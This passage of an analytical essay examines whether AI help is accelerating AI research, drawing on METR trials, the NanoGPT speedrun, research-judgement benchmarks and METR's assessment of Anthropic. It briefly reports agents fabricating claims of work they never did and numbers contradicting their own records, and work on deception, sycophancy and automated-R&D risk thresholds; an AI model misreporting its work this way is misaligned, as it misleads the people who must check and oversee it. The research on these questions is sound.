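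The second possibility fits the claim that AI help keeps progress linear much better than the first does. Naam nevertheless gives some of the most direct evidence for that claim, citing a report from Anthropic that more powerful AI has been key to maintaining the current pace of progress. If the report is right, the pace would already be falling without AI. But it is hard to see how AI help could have mattered so much if the loop is only a tenth as strong as it would need to be.

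### Replies to Naam

Naam sees no sign that progress is accelerating, and the record score on the public ECI has risen in a straight line since late 2024. But a straight line on the ECI represents exponential growth in effective compute, and the index covers only released models. METR used Anthropic's AECI and concluded that the company's progress had sped up and that AI was responsible for most of the change. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, cautions that METR's conclusion rests on data that aren't public, so outsiders have to guess how much of it to believe.

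Stretching the ECI scale so that every gap between models doubled would halve how much each point adds to research, but it would also double the points added by each gain in efficiency, so the product of the two numbers would stay the same. This holds only if both numbers come from compatible data. The estimate that a point is worth 15 to 30% more compute combines two studies with different tasks and generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that it is out of date.

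OpenAI's figures on tokens and experiments also have more than one possible interpretation. The number of experiments depends on how many chips a company has, so AI labour can't raise it much if the chips are already busy. AI could still make each experiment more useful, which a count of experiments wouldn't measure. But if chips do limit research, the loop is weak, regardless of what AI could achieve with more chips.

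Naam's estimate also leaves out the extra revenue that better models earn, which pays for more chips, data and experiments, and so leads to still better models. Naam acknowledges these feedback loops but considers them separately from the software loop. In the economists' fuller model, they add to the software loop, so progress could sustain its own acceleration even if the software loop alone were too weak. The revenue loops are slower because companies have to build data centres, and the same limits on power and finance that threaten the growth of compute generally can hold them back.

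Smith summarises a broader objection from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. AI went from poor at mathematics to better than the best people within a few years, and Patel argues that AI research shares the features that made this possible: answers that a computer can check, and many easy gains for a persistent worker who knows several fields. If Patel is right, measurements of how much AI helped in early 2026 are a poor guide to how much it will help in 2027. However, mathematical proofs need no expensive experiments, so the comparison holds only for part of AI research.

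Forethought and Naam disagree less about the difficulty of research than their conclusions suggest. The economists' value for the return to research effort is 1, near the middle of Forethought's final range of 0.5 to 2. Forethought assumes that AI has replaced every researcher, so doubling efficiency doubles the workforce, whereas Naam's range comes from a calculation in which AI still does a small part of the work. The feedback loop should become stronger as AI does more of it.

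Naam expects the loop to fall short even when AI does everything, and the spending method shows how that could happen. If experiments take 60% of research spending and AI takes over the rest, the strength of the loop would be between 0.4 and 0.8, still below 1. Full automation would be enough only if experiments took a smaller share of spending, or if a better model were worth more than the older data suggest.

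### Why the estimates differ

The first source of disagreement is how to measure research effort. Most estimates count people, but company headcounts include sales staff and lawyers, count a new graduate the same as a leading scientist, and leave out compute. Suppose that each year a company's research staff doubles, its compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, and efficiency triples. Measuring effort by headcount alone gives a ratio of 1.6. If effort also includes compute, and staff make up a third of research costs and compute the rest, effort grows about 2.8-fold a year and the ratio falls to 1.1.

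Spending seems a better measure of research effort because it covers every input, but it is hard to convert into effort. Compute gets cheaper every year while salaries do not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable price index for AI research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas used spending in November 2026. According to Smith, they found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last, and that ideas in AI were probably getting harder to find. Their result supports the claim that returns are diminishing, but not that progress has been constant.

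Companies also buy a lot of training data, and one view is that most of what analysts count as algorithmic progress comes from better data. If so, research effort should include spending on data. Leaving it out understates how fast effort is growing and overstates the returns to that effort.

Another problem is that dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort gives λ/β only if efficiency has been growing at a steady rate. In the laboratory from the earlier examples, both exponents are 0.5, and effort and efficiency both triple every year. If the laboratory suddenly starts to increase its effort ninefold each year, efficiency grows fourfold in the first year and 6.25-fold in the second. The calculation gives 0.63 and then 0.83, although the true ratio is still 1. A sudden increase in AI labour can therefore make returns appear to have fallen sharply when efficiency hasn't yet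 caught up.

Efficiency is hard to observe. Analysts usually estimate it as the part of a model's improvement not due to extra training compute, so any error in the compute estimate causes an error in the efficiency estimate. For example, a gain of 15 ECI points corresponds to a tenfold rise in effective compute. If the new model used four times as much training compute as the old one, better methods contributed a factor of 2.5. If it used the same amount, they contributed the full factor of ten. If research effort tripled, λ/β is 0.8 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

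Companies have published so little about training compute since 2024 that either case is possible for many models. Sam McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations suggests that outsiders may have overestimated compute and therefore underestimated the contribution of algorithms. If so, the returns to research would look better than in most estimates, unless Anthropic's research effort also grew faster than outsiders thought.

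### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on model size, whereas standard estimates use a single rate for all models. Cunningham and colleagues report that Gundlach's group estimated that pretraining became about 1.5 times as efficient each year for small models and 2.5 times for frontier models. Over five years, these rates compound to less than eightfold for small models and almost a hundredfold for frontier models.

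Part of the apparent return to research is therefore a return to having more compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of efficiency and compute. With compute at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. After that, research that raises efficiency further, even to 1,000, does not improve the laboratory's models until it has more compute.

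If real progress works even partly this way, estimates based on past data overstate what research could achieve with a fixed stock of chips. That weakens the case for runaway software progress.

However, researchers may have found methods that suit large models because those were the methods they looked for. A company that expects to have four times as much compute next year has little reason to improve small training runs, and a company short of compute could not test ideas for large ones. If compute stopped growing, research might shift towards getting more out of existing chips, as university laboratories do to some extent today. The low figure for small models could therefore understate what a determined effort to improve them would achieve.

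### The falling cost of a given level of ability

Some of the fastest estimates of improvement come from prices. Forethought cites an informal analysis estimating that the cost of running a language model of a given ability had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021, or fallen about tenfold each year.

The tenfold yearly fall in the price of running a model is not all growth in algorithmic efficiency. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Forethought attributes most of the fall to software but treats the figure as an upper estimate. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency also concern the compute needed to train a model, not the price of running one. Counting the whole fall as efficiency growth, with research effort tripling each year, would give a ratio of 2.1 and suggest high returns to research.

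The cost figure tracks how cheaply a company can match what an earlier model could do, so it also doesn't directly measure progress at the frontier. That cost could keep falling for a while even if the best models stopped improving, for instance because a company can train a small model on the answers of a large one.

But running costs matter a great deal for the feedback loop. When the cost of running AI at a given level of ability falls tenfold, a company can run ten times as many AI researchers at that level for the same money. Whether they produce much more research depends on what else they need, above all chips for experiments and people to choose the questions.

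## Experiments and records of what AI help adds to research

The economists' feedback loop depends on how much a better model adds to research, but they had almost no evidence of this. The existing evidence usually covers only one step between an AI tool and a better AI model. A tool may help programmers finish tasks sooner, and they may then write more code, run more experiments and make more discoveries. The gain can shrink at every step, so AI could make coding several times faster while barely speeding up discovery.

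### Trials with programmers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), yet the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. The tools in the trial are long out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement still matters because many figures for how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies come from staff estimates.

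A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) published results from more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new ones took 4% less. Neither result rules out zero effect, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

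METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers increasingly refuse to work without AI. Some wouldn't join a study that made them do half their tasks without it. 30 to 50% of the developers METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience.

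Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving is only 14%. A year later, AI halves the time for eight of the ten tasks, so the true saving is 40%. But the developer now keeps seven of those eight out of the trial, and the measured saving is 17%. Nearly flat results from a series of such trials would therefore be poor evidence that AI help had stopped improving.

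The hours developers record for a task have also become less reliable, because many developers now run several AI agents at once or work on something else while an agent runs. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and choosing the tasks itself instead of letting developers choose them. In its progress report, METR concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but it has no reliable estimate of how much.

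Code written faster with AI may also be worse. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI-written fixes that pass the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software fixes.

### From more code to more research

Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code into the company's shared codebase per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 METR note that this implies an uplift above 2x for individual Anthropic researchers from coding agents alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

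The simplest version of the argument uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1 − a).

Here *a* is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI, which Kwa takes to be half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula depends on an assumption about how well code can replace other research work, such as thinking and planning experiments. Kwa therefore also tried other values of the elasticity of substitution, σ, the same measure that Whitfill and Wu estimated for labour and compute. The table shows what an eightfold rise in code implies for three values of σ.

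| σ between code and other work | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The uplift hardly changes because researchers can shift their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they spend less time on it, so only an enormous speed-up could explain so much extra code, whereas a modest speed-up is enough if code is a good substitute and they spend more time on it. The eightfold rise rules out the extreme case in which code cannot replace other work at all, because even instant coding would then only double a researcher's output, since the other half of the work would fill all of their time.

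Kwa's result depends more on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.8, the real increase in code at Anthropic is about 4.4-fold and the uplift falls to 2.1. If half of the remaining code is also worthless, because nobody would have bothered to write it by hand, the uplift is 1.5. The result also depends on the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. If it was only 30%, the original eightfold rise implies an uplift of 1.9.

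Wordier code probably does not explain most of the recent rise, because AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output per person more than tripled over the next six months. A harder objection to answer is that more code need not mean more good ideas. Easier coding lets a team test more ideas, but the team may still find good ones no more often than before. Kwa's formula allows for this to some extent, since it turns an eightfold rise in code into less than a threefold rise in research, but nobody has measured whether that reduction is large enough.

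A researcher's uplift is also larger than the speed-up of research as a whole, because research needs compute as well as labour. Greenblatt has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. With those weights and fixed compute, an uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast. If that gain had built up over the same 16 ECI points as in the economists' calculation, the strength of the feedback loop would be about 0.23, less than a quarter of the level at which it would sustain itself.

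### Who made the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun

Researchers can use public contests to study discoveries instead of code. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small, 124-million-parameter language model to a set pretraining loss as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds, a 31-fold speed-up. Some of their ideas have spread to much larger models. The best known is Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted.

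In April, METR (2026) sorted the records by how deep each idea was and where it came from. Shallow and moderate ideas, such as switching to a new software library or adjusting a schedule, accounted for a factor of about 21 in the 31-fold gain, and deeper ideas accounted for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas that contributors took directly from elsewhere made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster.

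Only one of the first 20 records, the one that introduced Muon, rested on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contributors had apparently used up most of the ready-made ideas, as one would expect in a field where research gets harder. METR (2026) had expected progress to take more effort over time, but its July study found no sign that it did. Answers from two of the most active contributors imply about 16 hours of work for each further 1% of speed, and neither the effort nor the gain per record has changed much since January 2025. The evidence is thin, since it comes from two interviews and a language model's guesses about the effort behind each record, and it leaves out failed attempts.

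Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. All four date from late 2025 or early 2026 and came from specially built research systems rather than ordinary coding assistants. None of the ideas was deep, though one system discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. METR points out that four randomly chosen recent records by people might look much the same. The records also don't show how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

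METR's July study measured the "expenditure horizon" of AI agents, the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent for the same money. METR started six agent runs from a record set in March 2026 and spent more than $10,000. A 1% gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents' horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, enough for a person to gain about 1.2%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no gains distinguishable from statistical noise, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real but modest improvements.

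Even if an agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget, running it ten times won't give ten times the gain. METR explains this by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the fruit within its reach, and further runs search the same low branches. People work more slowly but can reach higher. On this account, agents give research a one-off boost each time their reach improves, and spending more on the same agent soon adds little.

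Newer models make more progress on the speedrun. The company Prime Intellect tests agents on a version in which contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, and the goal is to use as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made about 10,000 runs over two weeks in May. The best result was 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. In a later test, Prime Intellect compared models with a human record of 2,600 steps. Starting from 3,290 steps, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Fable 5 needed almost nine days but made half of its progress in the first 24 hours, which fits the apple-picking account.

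### Discoveries in security, mathematics and algorithms

If AI help sped up research in general, the number of discoveries should have started to rise faster. In August, METR (2026) looked for such a change in public records and found very different results in three fields.

Discoveries of security flaws in software rose sharply. The table compares all of 2025 with part of 2026.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Counted up to |
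|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 | 24 June |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 | 5 August |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 | 4 August |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 | 11 August |

AI clearly contributed to many of these discoveries. METR could confirm that AI found 18 of the 39 flaws in OpenSSL. But counting flaws overstates the gain, much as counting lines of code does, because the number of serious flaws increased less than the number of minor ones. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of newly disclosed flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have used rose by 10%. Attackers can take months or years to use a flaw, so the second figure may still catch up.

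METR found a likely acceleration in mathematics, but it was hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers doubled between January and July 2026, and AI contributed to solving three problems from well-known lists. METR called this weak evidence. Solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős also seem to be coming faster, but METR could not reliably date the earlier solutions.

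The number of papers is a poor guide in other fields too. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined papers posted online up to June 2026. Their number had grown fastest in AI, but the papers did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before.

METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area that matters most for the pace of AI. It followed seven long-running efforts, including a contest to train an image classifier quickly, the NanoGPT speedrun, and commercial software for scheduling and planning problems. None showed a change in slope like those in security or mathematics. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple AI system improved on the best known result in every optimisation problem they tried.

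The claim about linear progress predicts an unchanged slope. But if AI help is keeping progress linear, AI should account for a growing share of the improvements, and in most of these records it accounts for almost none. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained about 50 points a year on the standard scale of playing strength since 2013, on fixed hardware. The gains have stayed steady because people kept working on the program, and none are known to come from a language model.

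METR offers several reasons why the fields might differ. People may have spent more on finding security flaws; Anthropic, for instance, offered up to $100 million in free use of a model to find and fix them. Models may also be better suited to some fields, or companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Secrecy is a serious possibility in AI research because a more efficient training method is very valuable to the company that has it. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 will help develop frontier models. The public record could therefore miss an acceleration inside the companies.

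A large improvement to one component can also have only a small effect on the whole. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, made one important part of Gemini's training software 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%.

### Tests of research judgement

AI has made the most discoveries in fields where the goal is clear and results are easy to check. Much of AI research instead requires judgement about which questions to ask, which experiments to run and what the results mean. Researchers often call this judgement "taste".

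AI agents do very well when someone else has defined the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score and tried again.

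For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so it partly reflects luck. A further experiment is more informative about judgement. Thirty runs began from a human researcher's idea, and in another thirty the agents chose where to start. The two groups did about equally well. The agents' ideas were not especially original. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods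 used the same approach, from a 2023 paper. With a clear score and tests that used few resources, many attempts at conventional ideas were enough.

Models do much worse when they have to judge research without running it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and scored them on how often they chose the one experienced researchers preferred. Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Other human researchers would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. Almost all models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including some that led general tests of AI agents.

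Each score has a margin of about ten points either way, so differences between models are hard to interpret. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

It is also uncertain how well the researchers' preferences identify good research. Their agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals. After discussion, it rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only strongly held judgements, and to 77% when they also required a large difference in scores. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

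*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring results. Each model worked on a fixed research problem, choosing experiments and interpreting the outcomes, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. A model that matches an expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments gets a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 got 2.3 (interval 1.15 to 4.37) when compared with the best human attempt on each of eight problems. It cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts.

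The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But when Sherburn used the same data to measure how good the final results were, the doubling time was 14.6 months throughout.

Agents have been less successful at inventing methods. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to find a new training technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's gain, after thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This early version of the test covers only one technique, so the figure may not be typical.

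*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that gave a similar impression. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed one another's work. They often corrected their own claims and reliably checked results when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

### Is judgement the scarce input?

These results suggest an explanation for linear progress. AI makes coding and testing much faster, but people still have to decide what is worth testing, and good judgement is scarce. That scarcity would limit the gains from faster work, as the human tasks do in Benjamin Jones's model. Progress would be linear only if the supply of good judgement grew steadily.

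The value of a researcher's judgement depends on what a test costs. Suppose one idea in 20 works, and a researcher with good judgement can raise that to one in five. The average number of tests needed to find a working idea then falls from 20 to five. This saves only $30 if each test costs $2, so it is cheaper to let an agent try everything, but it saves $15 million if each test costs $1 million. Chen and colleagues studied cheap tests, which helps to explain why human ideas added nothing. A company that needs large training runs to check an idea cannot make 150 attempts.

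Judgement and compute are therefore partly the same bottleneck, because better choices let researchers get more from the same chips. On problems like those in *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5's multiplier of 2.3 would help as much as having 2.3 times the chips. If the multiplier kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold in a year, far faster than any company can add computing power. That would be hard to reconcile with a lasting limit on judgement, at least for designing experiments, but it would not show that AI can choose which problems to work on. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, argues that even if AI did all the research with an easily checked score, people would still have to decide which scores were worth improving.

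AI researchers also have weaknesses other than poor judgement. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test in which scientists at US national laboratories supplied the research directions and nine frontier agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers. None of the 135 papers met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 had failures of integrity, most often claims about work that the agent had never done or numbers that contradicted its own records. Because the scientists chose the directions, better judgement about what to study would not have fixed those papers. People would still have had to check the work, and time spent checking limits research just as time spent choosing questions does.

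## Measurements of research speed inside AI companies

AI companies use unreleased models in their own research, so progress could speed up inside a company before any change appeared in the public record. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most detailed attempt by outsiders to check for this. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

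METR called this access unprecedented. It still had to request each item separately, and Anthropic refused a few requests as too sensitive, according to PyTorchKR's detailed Korean summary, *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on 22 October. The public version is a summary, and Anthropic could remove anything confidential from it.

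### A pace about twice as fast

METR defines acceleration as the ratio of the current growth rate to an earlier one. On the AECI, where steady progress is a straight line, this is the ratio of points gained per year. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it is the ratio of the logarithms of the yearly growth factors. If efficiency used to triple every year, an acceleration of two means that it now triples twice a year, which is ninefold annual growth.

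Anthropic's AECI score rose by 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by 29 points a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier rate is close to that of the public ECI, whose record score has risen linearly since late 2024.

A model that Anthropic described after the assessment also fits a faster pace. In Kaplan's November figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an AECI of 130, and Anthropic's newest unreleased model has 186. If the company's top score had risen by 15 points a year throughout, it would have reached about 166 by November 2026. If the pace had increased to 29 points a year in October 2025, the score would have reached about 181.

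Estimates of the acceleration depend on choices made in the analysis, and METR's range from 1.1 to 2.9. The date chosen for the break matters most when few models come after it. In spring 2026, when Mythos Preview was new, Anthropic calculated a ratio of 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

Mythos Preview scored so far above earlier models that its score could reflect a one-off jump. To test this, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways. METR rejects a jump alone as the explanation, but dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. In that case, Anthropic would be gaining about 24 points a year instead of 29, and the jump would not necessarily happen again. dprkay guesses that the acceleration was about 1.5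 for much of 2026 and reached 2 only recently.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a change of slope. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos with no other change, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Mowshowitz also notes that adding the latest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

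When METR includes models from all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR says Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It also says Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, so a comparison across companies could hide some of its progress. In either case, 1.4 is a better guide than 1.9 to how much the industry's frontier has sped up.

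METR bases its overall judgement on the AECI and on evidence it cannot publish. Most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement covers well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about broader ones. METR also warns that the benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

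Even a 1.3x speed-up would matter, because METR's staff had thought a large speed-up unlikely. If research keeps getting harder and depends on compute, progress can double in speed only if some other input grows very fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. To isolate AI's contribution, METR compares the current growth rate with both the historical rate and the rate Anthropic would have in October 2026 if it could not use AI. In METR's hypothetical example, a quantity that used to double every year now grows ninefold a year, and would triple without AI. Measured in doublings per year, it grows 3.2 times as fast as in the past, but only twice as fast as it would without AI.

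The same calculation works for the AECI, on which Anthropic's yearly gain rose by 14 points. If AI accounts for 80% of that rise, or about 11 points, Anthropic would still gain about 18 points a year without AI. AI would therefore be making the company's progress about 1.6 times as fast.

This result fits poorly with the view that AI help only keeps progress linear. On that view, Anthropic's pace without AI should have dropped below the old 15 points a year. METR guesses it was slightly above that. If so, growth in staff and compute, together with other changes, was enough to offset any increase in the difficulty of research. For the pace without AI to have fallen, AI would have to account for more than 100% of the acceleration, rather than the 80% METR guesses. METR's public evidence doesn't rule this out, but its staff don't think it likely.

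METR thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR quotes 11 Anthropic researchers, by dprkay's count. One ranked hiring first among the causes, and another put it in the top two. A third favoured a different explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

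Anthropic may also have got its boost from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, as nostalgebraist suggests. In support of this explanation, the change is visible in Anthropic's public ECI scores and resembles OpenAI's in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to help much. The explanation fits less well with METR's view that AI's contribution has grown over time. However, METR expects AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 to be smaller than its effect on the current pace. Reinforcement learning could therefore explain much of the early acceleration, and AI help could explain why the faster pace has lasted.

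AI is still far from automating AI research. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

### What readers cannot check

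Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, telling METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the AECI trend, but they cannot check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI and for seeing no bottleneck ahead, which matter most for whether returns to research are diminishing.

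METR writes that much of the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

Two details of the process are relevant to that trust. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and safety research. One member of METR's team had also discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

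Anthropic's public statements have been more cautious than its private estimates. In April, its description of Mythos Preview put the speed-up from AI "well short" of a sustained doubling (quoted in Kwa, 2026). In August, Anthropic wrote in a public document that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of that document had a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

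The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning sign. The company compares its pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and considers whether AI could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In a November securities filing, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the full report, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

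### Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up

Google reached a very different conclusion about its own research a few weeks earlier. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) examines the risk of AI automating AI research and finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved.

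Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

If Google is right, DeepMind is a much better example of linear progress than Anthropic, because AI does a great deal of the work at DeepMind, yet the index keeps rising at the same rate. That would be expected if research were getting harder just as AI help increased, or if writing code faster did little for research. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how fast DeepMind's staff, experiments and total research effort had grown.

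DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to give a different account in an interview published on 29 November. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster launches.

The two statements do not strictly conflict, because AI can be a major factor in progress that continues at its old pace, as the claim about linear progress predicts. Nor are more frequent launches evidence of faster progress, since a company that gains 15 points a year could release two models that each improve on the last by 7.5 points, or four that each improve by 3.75. But Kavukcuoglu may also have meant that progress had sped up since the October report, or he may have used the term loosely.

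### Why the two companies may differ

Each company uses its own index, so a steady line at one and a bend at the other may partly reflect different tests. An index that relies heavily on software and mathematics would probably show a larger acceleration than one that gives more weight to images, speech or open-ended work. The measured acceleration also depends on the earlier rate of progress. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason it might have overestimated Anthropic's acceleration. A company that had already sped up in 2024 would show a smaller change because its starting rate would be higher.

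A recent acceleration is also hard to detect. If a company's pace doubled from 15 to 30 points a year, its index would be less than four points above the old trend after three months, while Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5's score is 6.5 points wide. A single model above the trend, such as Gemini 4 Argon, could reflect either the start of an acceleration or one large investment in compute. Anthropic had a similar problem in April, when the estimated ratio varied by more than a factor of two depending on where its analysts put the break.

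Unreleased models could widen the difference. METR's estimate includes several of them, and they are the best evidence that Anthropic's slope has changed. If DeepMind's index includes fewer unreleased models, it will show any change later.

The two companies may also work differently. The 88% figure measures how often people take part in a code change, not how much time they spend on it, so it doesn't settle this. If a change that once took an engineer five hours now takes five minutes of instructions to an AI agent, it still counts among the 88%, although the engineer is 60 times as fast. Conversely, a company could let AI make many small changes alone without speeding up its research.

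Anthropic's caution in August is a reason not to read too much into the word "significant" in Google's report. An acceleration by a factor of 1.2 or 1.3 might not seem significant to a company, and it would be hard to separate from noise in an index. It would also be consistent with the low end of what METR considers possible at Anthropic. The evidence that the companies really differ is therefore moderate, and much weaker than comparing "twice as fast" with "no speed-up" suggests.

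### Anthropic's automation index and staff estimates

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The index rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. PyTorchKR notes that Anthropic compiled the figures from its own data, so the index is a self-assessment.

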